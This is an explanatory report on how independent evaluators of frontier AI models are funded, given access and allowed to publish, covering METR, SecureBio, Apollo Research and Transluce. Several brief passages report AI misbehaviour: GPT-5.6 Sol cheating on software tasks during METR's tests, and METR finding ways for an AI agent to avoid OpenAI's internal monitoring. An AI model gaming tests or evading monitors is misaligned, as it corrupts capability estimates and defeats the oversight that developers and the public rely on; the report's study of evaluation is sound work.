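METR mainly studies whether AI agents could escape human control, but it also reviewed the safety tests for gpt-oss and investigated the cyber accidents of 2026. In a disclosure that Gyges quotes, METR says some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also says it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff.

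METR's conflict-of-interest policy requires it to list every potential conflict of the staff working on an assessment. METR itself then judges whether a reasonable outsider who read the full list would have "materially less trust in the assessment" (quoted in Bak-Coleman, 2026, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*).

Gyges believes METR would fail the standard for accountants, who would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly.

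METR has stricter rules on donations than SecureBio does. It can't accept money given by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Gyges argues that such money can still reach METR indirectly, and cites $10 million that METR received from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to go to METR, but admits having no proof.

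Anthropic is several steps removed from that grant, and a donor who invested in Anthropic years ago may not want METR's reports to flatter the company. But METR's rule covers only employees, so outsiders can't use it to work out how much of METR's budget comes from people who would gain if Anthropic's value rose.

Shares can create a more direct conflict. Koivula and Tlaie note that many skilled evaluators come from AI companies and often can't sell their shares for some time after leaving. Beth Barnes, who founded METR after working at OpenAI, had to wait for one of the company's occasional share sales, and OpenAI did not allow Barnes to donate the shares instead. In 2021, Barnes had made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of any OpenAI equity. Such a pledge greatly reduces, but does not eliminate, the personal gain from a rise in the share price.

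A developer may also want to buy the evaluator. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors, including Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire had turned it down (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). The refusal suggests that Goodfire's leaders value their independence, but its investors may still hope for another offer.

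Bak-Coleman traced the links between AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Page Hedley, who runs one member organisation, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed a philanthropic programme on AI. Bak-Coleman found that such careers were common and that much of the money came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement concerned with AI risk. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust an environmental watchdog with similar ties to BP and Shell.

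Bak-Coleman's argument is about how the field looks from outside, so showing that a particular person has sold their shares doesn't do much to answer it. However, the comparison with oil companies overlooks that many of these donors and evaluators entered the field because they feared advanced AI, which may bias them towards finding danger. Friendship with developers' staff might make them more lenient, and an outsider can't tell which influence is stronger. Excluding everyone with such a history would remove many of the people who know how to test the models.

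### A government tester that advises investors

Government institutes don't need a developer's money, but their governments often want the AI industry to succeed. Britain's AISI will help Sovereign AI, a new £500 million state venture fund in the same department, evaluate start-ups, according to Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*. The fund's chair, James Wise, told Transformer that the fund could simply ask AISI what it thought of a company.

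This conflict is minor for now, because AISI mostly tests models from large foreign developers. It would become serious if the fund invested in a company on AISI's advice and AISI later tested that company's model. A bad result would then embarrass AISI and reduce the value of a public investment. Foreign developers may also wonder whether AISI will use what it learns from their unreleased models to choose British competitors. The government could prevent both problems by keeping staff who advise the fund away from testing.

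CAISI is in a similar position, because its parent, the Commerce Department, also promotes American companies abroad.

### What happened when Gujarat changed how it paid auditors

The best evidence on whether payment affects an auditor's honesty comes from a two-year randomised trial with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. The trial, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) by Esther Duflo and colleagues, tested a different arrangement.

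About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians remeasured some of the emissions to check the auditors' work, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while the true share was 59%. Suspiciously many of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better firms. Plants with more honest auditors also reduced their pollution.

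The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show what a central fund would have achieved alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered as much as the source of the money, since an auditor who expects their work to be checked has good reason to report accurately.

Some AI tests would be just as easy to check. A second team could rerun a fifth of an evaluator's hacking challenges or virology questions on the same version of the model and compare the scores. But an expert's opinion that a model would help a novice can't be checked this way, because another expert may reasonably disagree. In biology, much of the most important evidence is expert opinion of this kind.

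Gujarat also had many auditors to choose from and a regulator that could punish plants, while only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for biological risk. Evaluators such as SecureBio publish their methods and depend on their reputation among other researchers, so their reports are probably far more honest than the Gujarat auditors' were. The 80% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much AI evaluations would improve. The more relevant finding is that the same firms reported differently under different arrangements, which suggests good character is not enough protection.

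### Disclosure and separate budgets

Disclosing these ties is the easiest remedy, and most evaluators already do this to some degree. Disclosure doesn't change an evaluator's incentives, but it lets readers treat a report with more caution. Few readers know how much caution is appropriate, because "The developer paid for this evaluation" could refer to 2% of an evaluator's income or 60%. Evaluators could publish the percentage, along with the value of any free tokens they receive and any shares their staff hold in the developer.

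Separate budgets, like SecureBio's, prevent a donor from paying for evaluations indirectly. They also make it harder for a manager to trade a softer report for a larger grant unnoticed. But staff in one division may still care whether colleagues in another keep their jobs.

### A pooled fund, random assignment and public money

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million for a leading developer, which is similar to the average audit fee of a large American company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and evaluators would have to stop working with a developer after a set period.

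A fund could also promise evaluators several years of income. This would meet another of the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions, that evaluators should be confident they will keep their funding after an unflattering report.

The proposal is weak because contributions would be voluntary. A developer that disliked the fund's choices could stop paying, so the fund's managers would have much the same reason to avoid offending developers as evaluators do now. A compulsory levy would be safer. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, should start the fund. Their suggested rate may also be too low for embedded evaluation, since Anthropic's planned $1 billion over five years averages $200 million a year, four times the top of their range.

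With a fund in place, random assignment would be simple in principle. The fund would keep a list of qualified evaluators, remove any with a serious conflict of interest, and pick one at random for each new model. A developer could no longer reward a friendly evaluator with another contract or punish a harsh one by withholding it.

The shortage of specialists would limit the benefit. If only three organisations could test for biological risk, each would have about an 80% chance of being randomly assigned to a particular developer at least once in four releases. Their staff would still get to know the developer's employees and might hope to work there. A new evaluator would also need time to learn the developer's systems, which is a problem when a test lasts only a week.

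Governments could pay for evaluations instead. Thurnherr and colleagues compare several ways to develop the tests, including using government institutes, working jointly with contractors, and giving grants to outside groups. They consider institutes most suitable where a test needs classified information or strong independence from developers, but note that using them is expensive and does little to build up other evaluators. Grants allow more experiments but give the government less control over quality. Governments could therefore choose differently by field, with their own staff writing nuclear tests and outside biologists receiving grants for virology tests.

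Some public money already goes to outside evaluators. METR lists AISI among its funders and has a contract with the European AI Office for technical advice. But a minister who wants to attract AI investment could cut the budget of a publicly funded evaluator that keeps finding problems. An evaluator with money from several governments and a pooled fund would be harder to pressure than one with a single source, even a public one.

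Developers decide which evaluators get to see an unreleased model, so even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer has a reason not to offend it. Kaufman considers this by far the most worrying incentive in the field and wants governments to address it by making evaluations compulsory.

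## Access, confidentiality and the right to publish

A developer that dislikes an evaluator's report can invite a different evaluator to test its next model, leaving the first to wait for the public release. SecureBio found the fault in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals in time for OpenAI to fix it only because SecureBio had early access. An evaluator might therefore soften the wording of a report to keep its early access, so that it can catch the next fault in time.

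The results can become biased even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer starts with five strict evaluators and five lenient ones, and after each release invites back 70% of the strict and 90% of the lenient (invented figures). After four releases, about one strict evaluator and three lenient ones would be left, even though no evaluator had become more lenient.

METR's recent experience is some evidence against this worry. In October 2026, it reported several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's internal monitoring. A month later, OpenAI had provisionally agreed to another METR assessment of its monitors, according to an OpenAI post that Mowshowitz quotes. But METR is unusually well known, and dropping it would attract attention, which gives it more protection than a small biosecurity firm has.

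### What OpenAI's contracts allow

Under the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, any work a tester creates using an unreleased model is confidential. This would include a biologist's own notes on a conversation with the model.

A tester may use its findings for research and academic publication, but not commercially. It must leave out confidential information unless OpenAI permits its use in writing, and OpenAI must review and approve the publication in writing. As written, the terms require this approval even for a paper that contains nothing confidential. The excerpts set no deadline for the review and don't limit the grounds for refusal. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The accuracy check could cause disputes, since a developer might consider it inaccurate to call a model's help "meaningful".

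The rules are less strict once a model is public. A model counts as public if OpenAI has released it by the proposed publication date, even if it was unreleased when the tester examined it. Another excerpt, apparently from a different type of agreement, lets researchers publish non-commercial results from the public version without approval.

However, this freedom covers only the version that OpenAI released. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 on two April checkpoints, and GPT-5.6 Sol partly on a railfree version. OpenAI is unlikely to release a railfree model to the public, so under this wording it keeps control over the best evidence of what a model can do when its safeguards fail. The second type of agreement lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, so results from April 2026 tests would stay confidential until April 2028, much too late to influence a release.

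OpenAI does approve critical work for publication. It lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that appeared after its review, and SecureBio has also published its own reports. These examples don't show how often OpenAI refused permission or asked for changes. The terms of its agreement with testers are confidential, so a tester may need permission even to explain the conditions it worked under.

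### OpenAI's approval of METR's GPT-5.6 Sol post

METR disclosed the conditions of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Its post begins with a notice that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the post. Lawyers would be expected to check for trade secrets, but communications staff are responsible for the company's reputation.

METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the evaluation only for confidential information and intellectual property, and says the review led to no changes in its conclusions or tone. METR could publish anything that depended only on information that was by then public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, although it strongly supported the arrangement as a step forward.

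The approved post included unfavorable results. METR had caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. This made it very hard to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust.

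OpenAI evidently didn't use its approval right to hide bad news here. But the right gives a developer a lot of power, because a post with only the first estimate would have misled almost everyone without containing a false statement.

### AEF-1 and SecureBio's rule on redactions

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions under which evaluators should work. SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, says it meets the requirements by choosing its own methods, controlling the analysis and writing of its public reports, and stating in the report if its access was too limited to judge some part of the risk.

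Developers see SecureBio's reports before publication and can identify confidential business information for removal, but they have no authority to remove results for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. It also withholds hazardous biological details, which it identifies using its BioTIER prompts or by consulting academics, civil society groups and governments.

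The rule lets readers tell whether a report leaves out a trade secret or a conclusion. SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's when disclosure is appropriate. This was useful for GPT-5.5 because OpenAI's summary left out the refusals that contained partial answers.

A standard written by evaluators doesn't bind a developer that hasn't agreed to it. If a contract gives the developer the right to approve publication, the evaluator can only negotiate a better clause or turn down the work. Because the field has so few specialists, a developer that is turned down may release the model with no outside biology test.

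### Anthropic's three levels

Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators on 15 October 2026. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, Anthropic decides what the evaluator needs for a narrow question and must approve anything the evaluator publishes. At the middle level, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require it to remove certain categories of information, but the evaluator can say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. The highest level has similar publication rights and adds access close to an employee's.

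Six METR staff have the highest level of access, about as much as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. Anthropic still withholds some information, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. It withholds the architecture because METR also works with competitors and could leak it by accident, but can share it if a risk assessment really needs it. The six are also walled off from the rest of METR.

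Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it makes the final decision on whether a passage belongs to a category it can redact. METR can tell the public how much access it received.

SecureBio had much weaker rights when it reviewed the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February risk report. It received the unredacted report and 110 pages of additional material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. But Anthropic could veto or redact the review, which came out in July. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very small but not negligible risk of enabling a catastrophe with known weapons. For new weapons, they considered the risk low but quite uncertain.

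That right of veto seems to conflict with SecureBio's own rule, though SecureBio wrote the rule for tests of models and this was a review of a document. SecureBio is now reviewing the same section of the August report. Anthropic says it will consider broader access after that review.

### How much Anthropic redacted in November

METR's work at Anthropic soon showed that a developer without a veto can still remove much of the evidence from a report. In November, Anthropic published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

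For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, which sounds broader than the fixed categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions difficult to describe without revealing what they covered. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In that report, by contrast, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from the exceptions it noted.

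METR was still able to disagree with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is important information for readers who trust METR, but others have little evidence to check, much as with the government's secret findings on nuclear risk.

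### OpenAI's embedded assessments

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that outside evaluators would get employee-level access there too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four evaluators. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described this pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

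The terms for Apollo and Transluce come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from statements that Mowshowitz quotes, and from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Most internal tools and systems | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts |
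| Redactions | Anthropic decides, within set categories | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | None announced | Needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, for information from talks with employees | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

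The last restriction is serious because Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model and may find something alarming there that it cannot publish. It will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to that committee. This is better than leaving the findings with the team that trained the model, but the foundation's board has almost the same members as the company's, so the committee does not provide outside review.

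Transluce and Apollo can both report how the limits affected their work. Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to cooperate, because published refusals would look bad.

METR will study one very large training run at OpenAI and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will mainly provide findings to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work and that the pilot as a whole is welcome but falls short of Altman's pledge.

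### Three dismissed researchers

Embedded evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October, five weeks before the pilot, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out.

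The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Either way, OpenAI employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something awkward unless the company specifies what they may share.

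### Do weapons specialists get the same access?

So far, developers have given the deepest access to people who study alignment, monitoring or the internal workings of models. None of OpenAI's four embedded assessments is about biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and METR's team is the only one at Anthropic's highest access level.

Some of this difference is justified. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. The danger also depended on how OpenAI contained and monitored its agents, which an outsider can't see by chatting with the model. But a virologist can learn a great deal about a model's biological knowledge from outside, provided the developer supplies a helpful-only version and enough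 time. For SecureBio's GPT-5.5 tests, having a version that would answer its questions mattered more than working on site at OpenAI.

Other biological questions require inside access. A specialist outside the company can't tell how many dangerous conversations its filters miss, what staff do when a filter flags an account, or whether managers quoted an expert's warning accurately. Answering the first two would require reading real conversations, and Anthropic excludes customer data even from METR's access. Anthropic could remove names and show a biosecurity specialist a sample of flagged and unflagged conversations. Because dangerous conversations are rare, the unflagged sample would have to be large or chosen with some other filter.

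Inside access would help less with testing models for nuclear risks, where classification is the main obstacle. Nobody seems to have announced an embedded chemical weapons specialist, and so few tests for chemical risks have been published that a good outside evaluation seems a more urgent first step.

### Is access the same as oversight?

Evelyn Aswad, in Just Security, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warn against assuming that evaluators with access will provide effective oversight. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer at Hugging Face, similarly says that evaluators need expertise in the particular system and that results are hard to compare if evaluators use different methods. Reproducing a test may also require the model's weights.

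The evidence supports only part of this criticism. Access has clearly given reviewers information that outsiders lacked. In October, METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's August risk report on misaligned models. Examples of worrying behaviour that were missing from the public version led METR to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

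METR can recommend publication but can't order it or delay a model's release. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any power METR has over it. The second point is true of any voluntary arrangement. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that supervisors station inside the largest banks, but unlike Anthropic, a bank can't ask its examiners to leave.

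A more basic difficulty, raised by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that auditors check claims against a standard, and companies don't yet make clear, standardised claims about losing control of AI for them to check. There is also no settled method for measuring that risk, and other researchers can't help develop one if the evidence stays private. This objection is weaker for biology and cyber tests that a second team can rerun, but it applies fully to expert opinion.

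### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Evaluations would be easier to compare if evaluators described their access in the same terms. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels. At AL1, evaluators can only query the model and receive little information about it. At AL2, they get partial access to its internals and substantial information. At AL3, they get full access to its internals and comprehensive information.

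Charnock and colleagues treat the time available as a separate aspect of access. Any report should state it separately, because a biologist might learn more from two months with a helpful-only model than from one week with its weights.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how much confidence an audit can justify. AAL-1 is an audit of a system over a limited period. AAL-4 involves continuous checks that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

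An evaluator with deep access could still provide little assurance. If the developer's staff choose which transcripts to show, for example, the evaluator can examine each one thoroughly without learning what is missing. Omissions can also be accidental, as when Anthropic's own search for cyber incidents missed a set of transcripts. An auditor would therefore need an independent way to check that the records are complete.

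Neither scale covers whether the evaluator could publish its findings. SecureBio had plenty of information for its review of the February risk report, but the developer had a veto over what it could publish, so a label for access alone would have made the review look stronger than it was. A report should state the publication terms beside the access level.

### The case for access required by law

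A legal right to test new models would remove much of the pressure on evaluators, because a developer could no longer punish a critical report by withholding the next model. It would also apply to developers that have made no promises. Developers have pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but Anthropic and OpenAI have interpreted that kind of commitment very differently. Anthropic notes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

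One published excerpt from OpenAI's contracts permits testers to make disclosures that a law or court order requires, as long as they try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. A legislature could therefore require evaluators to report certain findings, such as a model crossing a capability threshold, without waiting for every company to rewrite its agreements.

Compulsory access has its own risks. Each additional person with access to a model's weights is someone a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack. A law might also keep requiring today's tests when more capable models call for different ones. And employees may tell evaluators less than they do now if they expect a regulator to learn what they said.

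Lawmakers could reduce the first risk by requiring access to a helpful-only version of the model on the developer's computers, which is enough for most biological tests and doesn't require handing over the weights. The law could also set a deadline for the developer's review and let a third party, such as a government institute, settle disputes over redactions. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
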